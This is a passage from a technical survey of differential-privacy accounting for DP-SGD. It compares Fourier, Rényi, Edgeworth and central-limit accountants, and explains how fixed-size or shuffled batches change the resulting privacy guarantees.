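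The fast Fourier transform greatly reduces the computation this takes. It rewrites the n probabilities as n coefficients of waves of different frequencies, using a number of operations proportional to n log n. Two distributions can then be convolved by multiplying their coefficients at each frequency. Adding up T identical steps therefore means raising each coefficient to the power T and transforming back once. With 220,000 grid points, a direct convolution takes about 48 billion multiplications, while n log n is about 4 million.

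Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, turned this into an accountant for DP-SGD, which works as follows.

1. Choose a width W and a number of points n, and place n equally spaced points from −W to W. The spacing is h = 2W/n. Losses outside this range are ignored.
2. Find the probability of each grid value s for one step. An output z has loss ln(1 − q + q·e^((2z−1)/(2σ²))), so the output with loss s is z(s) = σ² · ln((e^s − (1 − q))/q) + ½. The density of the loss at s is the mixture density at z(s) times the slope of z(s), which is σ²e^s/(e^s − (1 − q)). Multiply by h to get a probability.
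3. Apply the fast Fourier transform.
4. Raise every coefficient to the power T. If the noise or sampling rate changes during training, multiply the coefficients of the different steps instead.
5. Apply the inverse transform, which gives the distribution of the total loss.
6. Add up (1 − e^(ε−s)) times the probability of s over all grid points s above ε. The result is δ.

To find ε for a given δ, the program repeats the last step with different values of ε, chosen by Newton's method. This takes little computation because the distribution of the total loss does not change.

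### Where the error enters

Koskela and colleagues tested the method with q = 0.01, σ = 1.5 and 10,000 steps. At ε = 1 the true δ is 0.0496014. With W = 12, a grid of 50,000 points gave 0.0491, and one of 200,000 points was correct to seven decimal places. With W = 2, even millions of points gave 0.0422. Both the coarse grid and the narrow one gave a δ that was too small, which would have overstated the run's privacy.

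The narrow grid fails because it leaves out totals above W and because the Fourier transform treats the grid as a circle. A total of W + 0.1 therefore reappears at −W + 0.1, where it adds nothing to δ. To choose a safe W, Koskela et al. bound the probability of large totals using the log-moments from Abadi et al. and Mironov et al. This bound can be loose because it only sets the width of the grid.

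The error from the spacing is harder to bound. Koskela and colleagues estimated it by comparing the results for n and 2n points, which is a good check but not a proof. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) gives a full error analysis, which also covers runs whose steps differ.

Moving all the probability that falls between two grid points to the higher one ensures that the grid never understates δ, because the formula for δ never decreases when a loss increases. Doroshenko and colleagues trace this method to the 2018 Privacy Buckets algorithm. Moving the probability to the lower point instead gives a δ that is too small, and the difference between the two results shows how much accuracy the grid has lost.

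The drawback of rounding every loss up is that the errors accumulate. With a grid spacing of h, each step's loss rises by about h/2 on average, so the total over T steps rises by about Th/2. For 10,000 steps and a spacing of 0.0005, this adds about 2.5 to ε, in an example where the true ε is below 1. To keep the increase under 0.01, the spacing has to be about 0.000002.

### Better grids

*Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) introduced the PRV accountant (for "privacy loss random variable"), which makes the rounding errors partly cancel. It rounds each loss to the nearest grid point and then shifts the whole grid slightly, so that the rounded distribution has the same mean as the original. Roughly speaking, each step's error is then as likely to raise the total as to lower it, so the sum of T errors grows like √T instead of T. The grid spacing can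 therefore be about 1/√T, whereas the earlier analysis needed about 1/T.

They also showed that the grid can be narrow. If the whole run satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the total loss falls outside the range from −ε − 2 to ε + 2 with probability at most 4δ/3. So W only has to be a little larger than the run's ε at a very small δ, and a Rényi accountant can supply a safe value.

The rounded distribution is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The guarantee comes from a theorem, which states that the computed curve δ̃ satisfies

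δ̃(ε + ε_err) − δ_err ≤ δ(ε) ≤ δ̃(ε − ε_err) + δ_err,

where the user chooses the errors ε_err and δ_err in advance. For the running example with ε_err = 0.01 and δ_err = 10^-8, their formula gives a spacing of about 0.00003 and a width of about 3.4, or 220,000 points. Rounding up on the same grid would raise ε by about 0.15. Gopi and colleagues checked their program on runs that use every record in every step, where the exact Gaussian formula is available, and the true curve lay between their bounds. The program refuses values of δ below 10^-10, where the rounding of ordinary computer arithmetic starts to matter.

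Doroshenko and colleagues kept the guarantee that the answer is never too small, and found the tightest upper bound for a given grid. Their method uses the curve of the hockey-stick divergence plotted against γ. This curve always bends upward, so a straight line between two of its points lies on or above it. If losses can only take values on the grid, the curve is made of straight segments that meet at the grid points. The method therefore computes the true curve at the grid points and joins them with straight lines. Any other valid upper bound on the same grid has to be at least as high at those points, and therefore everywhere.

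Joining the points amounts to splitting each bit of probability between the grid point below and the one above, in proportions that keep the average of e^L under Q unchanged. This adds a little spread instead of a systematic shift. In the running example, with a spacing of 0.0005, it raises ε by roughly 0.003, compared with 2.5 for rounding up.

Doroshenko and colleagues tested their method on DP-SGD with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 10^-5. It was about as accurate as Google's implementation of rounding up while using a grid 67 times coarser, and it ran about 300 times faster. It also matched the PRV accountant's accuracy while using a grid about 7 times coarser.

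Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization*, noticed that a single grid must be fine enough for one step, whose loss has a standard deviation of 0.0025 in the running example, and wide enough for the total, whose standard deviation is 0.25. Their two-stage method first adds up about √T steps on a fine, narrow grid. It then moves the result to a coarser, wider grid and adds up √T copies of it. In the running example, it adds up 100 steps and then 100 copies. More stages reduce the work further. In a test with 65,536 steps and q = 0.2, the two-stage method was 2.66 times faster than the best earlier program, a much smaller gain than the theory might suggest.

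The table shows how the running time grows with the number of identical steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the accuracy.

| Method | Main idea | Growth with T |
|---|---|---|
| Koskela and Honkela | Fourier transform with a full error analysis | T^1.5 |
| Gopi and colleagues | Rounding that preserves the mean | T^0.5 |
| Doroshenko and colleagues | Smallest upper bound on a given grid | T |
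| Ghazi and colleagues | Two grids, or many | T^0.25, or only logarithmic |

The first row applies when each step has an ε of about 1/√T. The method of Doroshenko and colleagues has a worse growth rate than the PRV accountant but was faster in their tests, so the growth rates do not determine which program is fastest in practice.

### Accounting without a grid

The moments accountant tracks the average of e^(λL) for positive λ. Zhu and colleagues replace λ with an imaginary number and track

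φ(t) = E[e^(itL)], where i² = −1.

Exact accounting can track the *characteristic function* of the privacy loss L, which is the expected value of e^(itL). As with the moments, the functions for independent steps multiply, so their logarithms add. Unlike the moments, the characteristic function exists even when the loss has very heavy tails, because e^(itL) always has absolute value 1. It also determines the distribution of the loss completely, and a stable numerical method can recover the distribution from it.

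For a Gaussian release without sampling, ln φ(t) = (it − t²)μ²/2, which is λ(λ + 1)μ²/2 with λ = it. The accountant stores such formulas, adds them exactly, and does no numerical work until δ is needed. It then uses numerical integration to compute the probability that L exceeds ε under P and under Q, and returns the first minus e^ε times the second. It doesn't require choosing a grid before the steps are known, which helps when combining different kinds of release.

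The sampled Gaussian mechanism has no known formula for φ, so the accountant must compute φ(t) numerically for each t. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method slower than the Fourier transform for DP-SGD.

### The same information as error rates

Dong and colleagues based exact accounting on the errors an attacker must make when guessing whether a record is in the dataset. If the attacker wrongly flags at most a fraction a of absent records as present, the *trade-off function* f(a) is the smallest fraction of present records they must miss. A procedure is *f-differentially private* if no attacker can do better than f on any adjacent pair of datasets. The μ-Gaussian guarantee is the special case where f is the trade-off function for telling apart two normal distributions.

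A single (ε, δ) guarantee bounds the error rates by two straight lines, and f is the curve formed by the lines for all values of ε together. The function f and the curve δ(ε) therefore contain the same information. Bok calls all accountants built on this information "lossless" and notes that they share the same dominating pairs. When a lossless and a Rényi accountant use the same pair, the lossless one never gives a larger ε, but with fixed-size batches they can use different pairs.

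If sampling puts the record in the batch with probability q, the attacker's success rate is q times the rate with the record in the batch plus 1 − q times the rate for pure guessing. In the running example, an attacker who wrongly flags 5% of absent records catches 8.15% of present ones after one step without sampling. Sampling with q = 0.01 lowers this to 0.01 · 8.15% + 0.99 · 5% ≈ 5.03%.

Composition is also exact in theory. The trade-off function for two steps is the one for independent draws from each step's pair of distributions. But computing the function directly for thousands of steps is impractical, and Dong and colleagues proved a limit theorem rather than giving a numerical algorithm.

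### The central limit approximation

Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for privacy. When a run has many steps and each reveals very little, the trade-off function of the whole run approaches that of a μ-Gaussian guarantee, for some μ.

For DP-SGD we can find μ from the earlier expansion of the log-moments. To leading order, T steps have K(λ) = ½Tq²λ(λ + 1)(e^(1/σ²) − 1). A single Gaussian release has K(λ) = ½λ(λ + 1)μ². The two are equal if

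μ = q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

In *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), Bu, Dong and colleagues based an accountant for neural-network training on closed-form bounds of this kind. In the running example q√T = 1, so μ = √0.0645 ≈ 0.254, which the exact Gaussian formula from Balle and Wang converts to ε ≈ 0.94 at δ = 10^-5. One unsampled release at σ = 4 has μ = 0.25, so the run of 10,000 sampled steps reveals about as much as a single step that uses every record.

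When the noise level σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so μ is close to q√T/σ. As σ falls below 1, the exponential term grows rapidly and μ rises steeply.

### Why the approximation can understate ε

The theorem describes the limit as the number of steps grows, so the normal approximation has some error in any real run. The error matters because δ depends on the far tail of the loss, where the approximation is least reliable. In the running example, ε = 0.94 is more than three and a half standard deviations above the mean of the total loss.

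For DP-SGD, the normal approximation errs in the unsafe direction, by understating the privacy loss. When a record is removed, the loss of a sampled step is skewed to the right, because it has a lower limit but no upper one. Its skewness, a measure of this asymmetry, is about 0.8 for one step at σ = 4 and about 6 at σ = 1, while a normal distribution has a skewness of zero. Adding up T steps divides the skewness by √T but never removes it, so the true loss has a heavier upper tail than the approximation.

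The limit-theorem approximation is accurate with 10,000 steps at σ = 4, where correcting for skewness raises ε only from 0.942 to 0.947. In the test by Koskela and colleagues at σ = 1.5, it gives δ = 0.0494, and the true value is 0.0496. With less noise and fewer steps, it can fail badly. For a single step with q = 0.01 and σ = 1, it gives ε = 0.037 at δ = 10^-5, more than five times smaller than the true value of 0.20. A limit theorem isn't meant for a single step, but the formula doesn't show when T, the number of steps, is too small.

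Gopi and colleagues found that the approximation significantly understated ε in a more realistic setting, with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10^-7, but Bu and colleagues found it very accurate in the settings they tested. Both findings are consistent with the skewness being much larger at low noise. A Rényi bound that is too loose reduces accuracy unnecessarily, but an ε that is too small means the people in the data have less privacy than they were promised.

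The standard Berry–Esseen theorem limits the error of the normal approximation to a multiple of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. For 10,000 steps, 1/√T is 0.01, a thousand times larger than δ = 10^-5, and adding an error of that size to δ would make the guarantee useless. In *Rejoinder* (2021), their reply to commentators on the Gaussian differential privacy paper, Dong and colleagues suggested a finer analysis of the privacy loss as one way to sharpen the theorem.

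### The Edgeworth accountant

*Edgeworth Accountant* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) carries out such an analysis. An Edgeworth expansion starts with the normal approximation and adds correction terms, beginning with one for skewness. The paper applies this expansion to the total privacy loss and computes δ from the corrected distribution, without using μ. The correction from 0.942 to 0.947 above is the first term of such an expansion.

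The accountant has two versions. The approximate version returns a single estimate, which is more accurate than the central limit formula but can still be too low. The interval version also bounds the error of the expansion. It returns upper and lower limits on the true value that hold for any finite number of steps, and the upper limit is the one to use in a published guarantee.

Its main advantage is speed. The running time does not grow with T when the steps are identical and grows linearly with T when they all differ, whereas the running time of the general version of the PRV accountant grows at least like T^1.5. However, the interval is narrow only if T is large or the expansion includes enough correction terms. For short runs, a Fourier accountant can reduce its error by using a finer grid.

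## How far apart are Rényi and exact accounting, and can Rényi win?

With Poisson sampling under add-or-remove adjacency, an exact accountant never gives a larger ε than a Rényi accountant. The Rényi ε is typically about 10% too high in long runs and can be five times too high in very short ones. However, Bok showed in October 2026 that with fixed-size batches under replace adjacency, a Rényi accountant can give the smaller ε, by up to 13% in the settings tested.

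### The gap in the running example

Abadi and colleagues reported ε ≈ 1.26 for the running example, and the sharper conversion rule lowers this to about 1.04. The central limit formula, with its correction for skewness, puts the true value near 0.95. The published figure was therefore about a third too high, and the old conversion rule caused more than two thirds of the excess.

The remaining difference of 0.09 matters in practice. At ε = 1.04, an exact accountant would allow about 11,700 steps instead of 10,000, or the same 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of about 3.7 instead of 4.

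Koskela and colleagues published an exact value in 2019 that provides a second check. With q = 0.01, σ = 1.5, 10,000 steps and ε = 1, the true δ is 0.0496. For the same run, the sharper conversion rule gives 0.109 and Mironov's gives 0.63. A δ this large is too large for practical use, but the example shows how much of the apparent gap between Rényi and exact accounting can come from the conversion.

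The next table extends the comparison to other runs at δ = 10^-5. The two rows with a stated μ describe long runs whose total privacy loss is close to that of one Gaussian release.

| Run | Exact ε | Rényi, sharper rule | Rényi, Mironov's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, q = 0.01, σ = 4 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| One step, q = 0.01, σ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Long run, μ = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
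| Running example | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Long run, μ = 2 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.6 |

For long runs, the sharper rule overstates ε by 7% to 10% compared with exact accounting. Mironov's rule overstates it by 16% when the exact ε is 10 and by about 40% when it is 0.34, so the older rule's relative error was largest for runs with strong privacy.

The gap does not close as the number of steps grows. Bu and colleagues proved that their analysis based on trade-off functions is asymptotically sharper than the moments accountant for DP-SGD. In the limit, the run behaves like a single Gaussian release. Converting that release's Rényi bounds is still lossy because other mechanisms satisfy the same bounds. For example, Zhu and colleagues show that randomized response that reports the truth 73% of the time satisfies every Rényi bound of a Gaussian release with σ = 1.

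### What the published comparisons measured

Most published comparisons between the two kinds of accountant date from 2019 to 2021, and several used the older conversion rule.

Koskela and colleagues compared their Fourier accountant with TensorFlow's moments accountant, which uses the tail bound that became Mironov's rule. They ran the comparison at q = 0.01 and σ = 1, 2 and 3, for up to 10,000 steps. They also tested Zhu and Wang's tighter 2019 Rényi bound for Poisson sampling at δ = 10^-6. They described the gap between this bound and the exact ε as small, except over few steps, where both older methods missed the true value.

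Their first method estimated its numerical error without proving a limit on it. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020) gives strict lower and upper bounds on δ by replacing the density of the privacy loss in each grid cell with its smallest and then its largest value. The paper compares these bounds with TensorFlow's moments accountant at q = 0.02, σ = 2 and ε = 1. Its abstract reports a reduction of up to 75% in noise variance, but that figure is for binomial noise, measured against an earlier bound for the same noise, and doesn't measure the gap between Rényi and exact accounting for DP-SGD.

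Gopi and colleagues tested a harder case, with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10^-7, and found that the Rényi accountant significantly overestimated ε. They describe it as equivalent to the moments accountant, which suggests they used the older conversion. A better conversion would have narrowed the gap but not closed it, because the low noise also contributes to the overestimate.

Doroshenko and colleagues compared exact accountants only with each other, but they provide a rigorous way to measure the gap between Rényi and exact accounting. Besides the upper bound on δ, they construct a lower bound using a greedy algorithm and a convex hull. The true δ lies between the two bounds, so when they nearly coincide, any Rényi value above them is provably loose. They also proved that, unlike the upper bound, the lower bound has no single best choice for a given grid.

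### Why short runs and low noise are the worst cases

A short run should use a very high order, because the part of ε that comes from the conversion falls as the order rises and does not depend on the number of steps. But the Rényi curve of a sampled step turns sharply upward at the order 1 + 2σ² ln(1/q), which limits how small ε can get.

In the setting of Gopi and colleagues, the Rényi divergence turns sharply upward at order 9.8. As a result, even for a single step, a Rényi accountant cannot give an ε below about 1.5 with the sharper conversion rule, or about 1.9 with Mironov's, while the exact ε is 0.13. This lower limit explains why the error is worst when the run is short, the noise is low and the true ε is small.

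As a run gets longer, its total privacy loss grows and the best Rényi order falls. Once that order is well below the turn, the floor no longer matters, and the only loss left comes from converting the Rényi bound to (ε, δ). Gopi and colleagues put typical training runs between 1,000 and 300,000 steps, so runs with ample noise often reach this point, though runs with σ below 1 may not.

The number of steps that a privacy budget allows grows roughly with the square of ε, so an accountant that overstates ε by 10% wastes about a fifth of the possible steps. Gopi and colleagues note that if tighter accounting lowers ε from 2 to 1, training can run for four times as many epochs.

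### What changes with fixed-size batches

Now suppose that every batch contains exactly b of the n records, chosen uniformly at random, and that adjacent datasets differ by replacing one record. Each record is still in a given batch with probability q = b/n, but when it is absent, another record takes its place, whereas with Poisson sampling the batch would be one record smaller.

One step therefore involves three clipped gradients: that of the original record, that of its replacement, and that of whichever other record fills the place. Any two of these are at most 2C apart, where C is the clipping norm. We can measure distances in units of the noise and put the third gradient at the origin. The original record then lies at a point a and the replacement at a point b, and the two output distributions are

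(1 − q) · N(0, I) + q · N(a, I) and (1 − q) · N(0, I) + q · N(b, I),

where I means independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. The points 0, a and b form a triangle with no side longer than Δ = 2/σ.

The accountant has to find the worst triangle, which depends on the privacy measure. If b is at the origin, the accountant compares a mixture with a normal distribution, and if a is at the origin, it compares the same two distributions in reverse order. If the triangle is equilateral, both distributions are two-dimensional mixtures.

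An exact accountant needs a dominating pair, which must be at least as distinguishable as every triangle at every threshold γ = e^ε, including thresholds below 1. Bok shows that no single triangle achieves this. The accountant has to cover the mixture against the plain distribution for thresholds above 1 and the reverse for thresholds below 1. The standard solution, from Zhu and colleagues, is an artificial pair that matches one triangle above 1 and the other below it.

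That artificial pair is more distinguishable than either triangle. Its loss is unbounded on both sides, while each triangle's loss is bounded on one. The pair is a valid worst case, but it overestimates the privacy loss, and the overestimate grows with every step.

Running the calculation once for each ordering and keeping the larger result does not avoid this. The gradients depend on the current parameters, so the original record may have the unusual gradient in one step and the replacement in the next. Neither calculation covers a run that mixes the two kinds of step.

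### The pair that a Rényi accountant can use

A Rényi accountant works at one order α at a time, so its dominating pair only has to be the worst at that order. The accountant can therefore use a single triangle, and it can choose a different one for each order. Bok finds the worst triangle as follows.

1. The Rényi divergence depends only on the lengths of a and b and the angle between them, so two dimensions are enough, however many parameters the model has.
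2. Lengthening the sides cannot reduce the divergence, because anyone could produce the outputs of the smaller triangle from those of the larger one by shrinking them and adding noise. At least two of the three sides must therefore have the full length Δ.
3. If a and b both have length Δ, the divergence grows as they move apart, until the third side also has length Δ.
4. This leaves triangles in which the side between a and b has length Δ, and so does either a or b. A reflection argument shows that the divergence is at least as large when a is the longer one.

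The remaining candidates form a family with one parameter u between 0 and ½:

a = Δ · (1, 0) and b = Δ · (u, √(2u − u²)).

At u = 0, b is at the origin and the pair is the familiar mixture against a normal distribution. At u = ½, the triangle is equilateral. Bok proves that u = 0 is the worst choice at high orders and u = ½ when q is small enough for the given order. In other cases, a program searches the interval, discarding parts that cannot contain the maximum, and rounds its answer up so that the bound remains valid.

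For small q, the bound for one step is approximately

R(α) ≈ α(e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²))q² − ½α(e^(12/σ²) − e^(8/σ²) − 2e^(4/σ²) + 2e^(2/σ²))q³.

Take q = 0.01, σ = 3, T = 8,000 and δ = 10^-6. The best whole-number order is 8, where the steps cost 1.965. The sharper rule then gives

1.965 − 0.134 + 1.677 = 3.51,

which is Bok's published value. The exact accountant gives 3.88.

### The earlier Rényi bounds

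Two earlier Rényi bounds cover the same setting. The first, a formula from Wang and colleagues for fixed-size batches, works for any kind of noise. For Gaussian noise, its leading term is 2α(e^(4/σ²) − 1)q². This is 3.6 times the leading term above at σ = 3, and the ratio approaches 4 as σ grows.

Birrell, Ebrahimi and colleagues published the second bound in 2024, specifically for Gaussian noise. Its leading term is already the same as Bok's, but its q³ term is positive and grows with the square of the order. In the example above, at order 8, this term adds 28% to the leading term, while Bok's q³ term subtracts about 1%. The 2024 bound comes from a Taylor expansion, and at low noise the remainder becomes so large that ε exceeds 100.

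### Who wins where

Bok compared the four methods with q from 0.0025 to 0.04, σ from 1 to 8, and 250 to 64,000 steps. All the Rényi figures use the sharper conversion rule. The exact figures use the algorithm of Doroshenko and colleagues with a grid spacing of 0.0001, which is fine enough that rounding can't explain the differences. The table shows some of the results at δ = 10^-6.

| q | σ | Steps | Bok (Rényi) | Birrell and colleagues (Rényi) | Wang and colleagues (Rényi) | Exact |
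|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1 | 250 | 6.40 | over 100 | 6.84 | 5.10 |
| 0.0025 | 2 | 250 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.0025 | 2 | 8,000 | 1.64 | 2.36 | 2.61 | 1.68 |
| 0.0025 | 2 | 64,000 | 4.77 | 5.50 | 8.26 | 5.31 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 250 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 8,000 | 3.51 | 4.11 | 7.44 | 3.88 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 8,000 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 2,000 | 15.22 | 46.26 | 29.75 | 17.37 |

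Bok's accountant gave a smaller ε than the exact accountant in 91 of the 133 settings reported at this δ, and it always improved on the two earlier Rényi bounds. The exact accountant gave the smaller ε in every setting with σ = 1 and in most of the short runs.

The largest Rényi advantage at this δ is almost 13%, at q = 0.01, σ = 2 and 32,000 steps, but ε is about 16 there, which offers little protection under either accountant. At more useful values of ε, the advantage reaches 8% to 10%. For the run with q = 0.01 and σ = 3, interpolating between Bok's values suggests that the exact accountant reaches ε = 3.51 after about 6,700 steps. The Rényi accountant therefore allows about 20% more training for the same guarantee.

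The exact accountant's advantage can be much larger. At q = 0.0025 and σ = 2, it gives ε = 0.33 after 250 steps, while the Rényi accountant gives 1.03. The Rényi divergence rises sharply at higher orders, which limits the best whole-number order to 12. At that order, the conversion to (ε, δ) accounts for 0.94 of the 1.03, and the 250 steps add only 0.09. With exact accounting, the same ε of 1.03 would allow about 3,200 steps.

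The losses at σ = 1 have the same cause. Under replace adjacency the sensitivity is 2C, so σ = 1 gives as little protection as σ = 0.5 under add-or-remove adjacency. With q = 0.0025, the Rényi divergence starts to rise sharply at order 4, so the accountant has to use order 3. At that order, the log(1/δ)/(α − 1) term in the conversion to ε is 5.95, which already exceeds the exact ε of 5.10.

With fixed-size batches and replace adjacency, the running example would have an ε of about 2.4 at δ = 10^-5 under Bok's accountant and 2.6 under an exact one. With Poisson sampling and add-or-remove adjacency, the values were 1.04 and 0.95. Most of the increase comes from the doubled sensitivity.

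### Why the advantage grows with the number of steps

Bok explains the reversal by letting the number of steps grow while q shrinks, with Tq² held constant. In this limit the exact accountant's result becomes that of a single Gaussian release with

μ_E² = 2Tq²(e^(4/σ²)Φ(3/σ) + 3Φ(−1/σ) − 2).

The Rényi bound becomes that of a Gaussian release with

μ_R² = 2Tq²(e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²)).

Bok proves that μ_E is always larger than μ_R. For q = 0.01, σ = 3 and 8,000 steps, μ_E is 0.82 and μ_R is 0.71.

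A Gaussian release with μ = 0.71 has an exact ε of about 3.30 at δ = 10^-6. Converting from the Rényi curve adds about 0.2, giving 3.51. The exact accountant has no conversion loss, but its artificial pair adds almost 0.6, giving 3.88. The Rényi accountant therefore gives the tighter bound here.

The ratio μ_E²/μ_R² depends only on σ. It is 1.12 at σ = 1, 1.37 at σ = 2, 1.35 at σ = 3 and 1.18 at σ = 8. This matches the pattern in Bok's results, where the Rényi accountant gains most around σ = 2 and 3 and almost ties with the exact one at σ = 8.

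A smaller δ also favors the Rényi accountant. When ε is large, the Rényi δ shrinks roughly like e^(−ε²/(2μ_R²)) and the exact δ like e^(−ε²/(2μ_E²)), so the ratio of the Rényi δ to the exact δ goes to zero as ε grows. In the σ = 3 example, the Rényi advantage rises from 9.4% at δ = 10^-6 to 10.5% at δ = 10^-8, where the Rényi accountant gives ε = 4.13 and the exact accountant gives ε = 4.61.

### The true value lies below both

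The word "exact" is misleading for fixed-size batches. The accountant calculates δ exactly for its artificial pair, but a training run may reveal less than that pair does. Bok's equilateral triangle, which places three gradients 2C from one another, is also too pessimistic. Clipping confines every gradient to a ball of radius C, so two gradients can be 2C apart only if both have length C and they point in opposite directions. No third gradient in the ball can be 2C from both.

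An actual pair of datasets gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose that every record has a gradient of length C in the same direction, except for one record whose gradient points the opposite way. The adjacent dataset replaces that record with one like the others. This pair corresponds to the triangle with b at the origin, and for q = 0.01, σ = 3 and 8,000 steps the central limit formula gives it an ε of about 3.1. The true ε of the run therefore lies between about 3.1 and 3.51, so a better method could improve on Bok's bound by at most about 0.4.

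The same dataset shows that an exact calculation can understate ε if it starts from the wrong pair of distributions. In an early exact analysis of fixed-size batches, Koskela and colleagues compared two mixtures whose shifted parts are centered at +1 and −1, in units of C. That choice assumes that nothing takes the place of an absent record. In the example, it would give an ε of about 2.7, which is lower than the ε for the real pair.

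### Why Poisson sampling does not allow a reversal

When both accountants use the same pair of distributions, the Rényi accountant cannot give a smaller δ than the exact accountant. The exact accountant calculates the pair's true δ for each ε, while the Rényi accountant calculates an upper bound on that δ from the pair's Rényi divergences.

Poisson sampling with add-or-remove adjacency is such a case. The record is in either the first dataset or the second for the whole run, so the direction is the same at every step. The exact accountant can therefore treat adding and removing separately, without an artificial pair.

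The Rényi accountant uses the removal pair at every order, since removal always has the larger Rényi divergence. Its bound is therefore at least the exact δ for removal, and also at least the exact δ for addition, whose Rényi curve is lower. This applies to the running example, so its Rényi value of 1.04 cannot be smaller than the exact one. A program that approximates the exact value on a coarse grid can return a number slightly above the Rényi one, but a finer grid removes that error.

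Bok leaves open whether an exact accountant could regain its advantage for fixed-size batches. A dominating pair that has to be the worst only at some thresholds might make this possible, but earlier work showed that the obvious version of this idea gives invalid guarantees. Both accountants give valid upper bounds for the same run, and neither calculation uses the training data, so a practitioner can run both and report the smaller ε without any additional privacy loss.

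## What happens when batches are not drawn as the accountant assumes?

An accountant's ε is valid only for the sampling scheme its formulas assume. Most accountants assume Poisson sampling, while most training code shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches. In the running example, this mismatch can make the true ε about 13 when the accountant gives 0.95. For years, many researchers treated the mismatch as harmless.

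### Shuffled batches and Poisson batches

Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning*, compare shuffling with Poisson sampling using ten records and ten steps. Shuffling puts every record in exactly one batch. In their example of Poisson sampling with q = 0.1, three of the ten batches were empty, record 7 was in four batches, and records 0, 6 and 8 were in none.

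Batches that vary in size are awkward for the software and chips that train neural networks, as *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) explains. JAX recompiles a function whenever the shape of its input changes, and TensorFlow rebuilds its computation graph. Google's TPU chips require every operation to have a fixed shape. If several chips share a batch, its size must also be a multiple of the number of chips. Poisson sampling also needs random access to the records, which is slow when the dataset does not fit in memory.

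Shuffling avoids these problems, and ordinary training pipelines already do it. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), leading implementations of DP-SGD therefore often shuffle the data but report the privacy guarantee for Poisson sampling.

### The 2019 warning

Yu and colleagues derived a separate guarantee for shuffled data. Each record appears in only one batch per epoch, so an epoch has the same ρ (the zCDP parameter) as a single step that uses every record. The total over E epochs is ρ = E/(2σ²), whatever the batch size. In their test, this gave ε = 21.5 after 400 epochs, while the moments accountant gave ε = 1.67 for random sampling.

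They concluded that the moments accountant underestimates the privacy loss of shuffled training. Their numbers do not quite prove this, because 21.5 is only an upper bound on ε. It does not account for the attacker's uncertainty about which batch contains the record, so the true ε could be much lower. Proving an underestimate requires a lower bound, which means finding two adjacent datasets whose outputs under shuffled training are easier to tell apart than the accountant's ε allows.

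### How the other records reveal the batch

Chua and colleagues found such a pair in 2024. They use *zero-out adjacency*, where one dataset contains the record and the other replaces it with a blank whose gradient is zero. This keeps the number of records fixed, as equal batches require. For Poisson sampling, zero-out and add-or-remove adjacency give the same ε.

Suppose the clipping norm is 1, every ordinary record has a gradient of −1, and the protected record has a gradient of +1. A batch of b ordinary records sums to −b. The batch containing the protected record sums to −b + 2, or −b + 1 if a blank replaces that record. One batch in the epoch therefore differs from the others whether or not the record is present, and the attacker only has to judge whether it differs by 2 or by 1.

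With Poisson sampling, no batch is unusual when the record is absent. The likelihood ratio of a step is 1 − q + q·e^ℓ, where ℓ is the loss without sampling, so sampling reduces a large loss by about ln(1/q), which is 9.2 for q = 1/10,000. With shuffling, one batch is unusual whether or not the record is present, so the factor of 1/10,000 appears in the probability of the output under both datasets and cancels. If the noise is low enough for the unusual batch to be recognizable, the attacker does as well as if they had known in advance which batch it was.

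Chua and colleagues calculated ε for one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10^-6. With σ = 0.5, the exact accountant for Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96, and a Rényi accountant gives one below 3.43. The true ε with shuffling is above 10.994. Taking the batches in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection. The difference of about 9 between shuffling and Poisson sampling is close to ln(10,000). At this noise level, the choice of sampling scheme changes ε far more than the choice between a Rényi and an exact accountant.

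At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling. At σ = 0.4 and ε = 4, δ is at most 1.18 × 10^-5 for Poisson sampling and at least 0.226 for shuffling.

Poisson sampling can be less private than fixed-order batching. Chua and colleagues prove that, for any noise level, Poisson sampling has the larger δ once ε is large enough. A record can join several Poisson batches in one epoch, and in those rare cases more information about it leaks than if it had appeared exactly once.

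### Shuffling over many epochs

The result above covers a single epoch, but most training runs have many. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the lower bound to two common practices: shuffling once and reusing the order in every epoch, and reshuffling before each epoch.

Reusing the same order in every epoch is much worse, because the record stays in the same position and the attacker can average the noisy sums from that position. The running example has 100 epochs of 100 steps, so averaging the 100 sums reduces the effective noise multiplier from 4 to 0.4. The lower bound of Chua and colleagues then gives ε ≈ 13.2 at δ = 10^-5, the same as the upper bound for fixed-order batches, while the exact ε for Poisson sampling is 0.95.

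Reshuffling in every epoch prevents this averaging, and at σ = 4 the noise hides the unusual batch fairly well. For the running example, the central limit approximation to the lower-bound pair gives ε ≈ 1.1. The true ε lies between about 1.1 and 13.2, and the available theory does not narrow this range much. Chua and colleagues found that earlier upper bounds for shuffling were often no better than the bound for fixed-order batches.

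Data loaders can be even less random in practice. TensorFlow's shuffle function draws each record from a buffer of limited size. If the buffer can't hold the whole dataset, the first records in the dataset tend to land in early batches, and neither version of the analysis covers this.

### When the worst case changes with the number of steps

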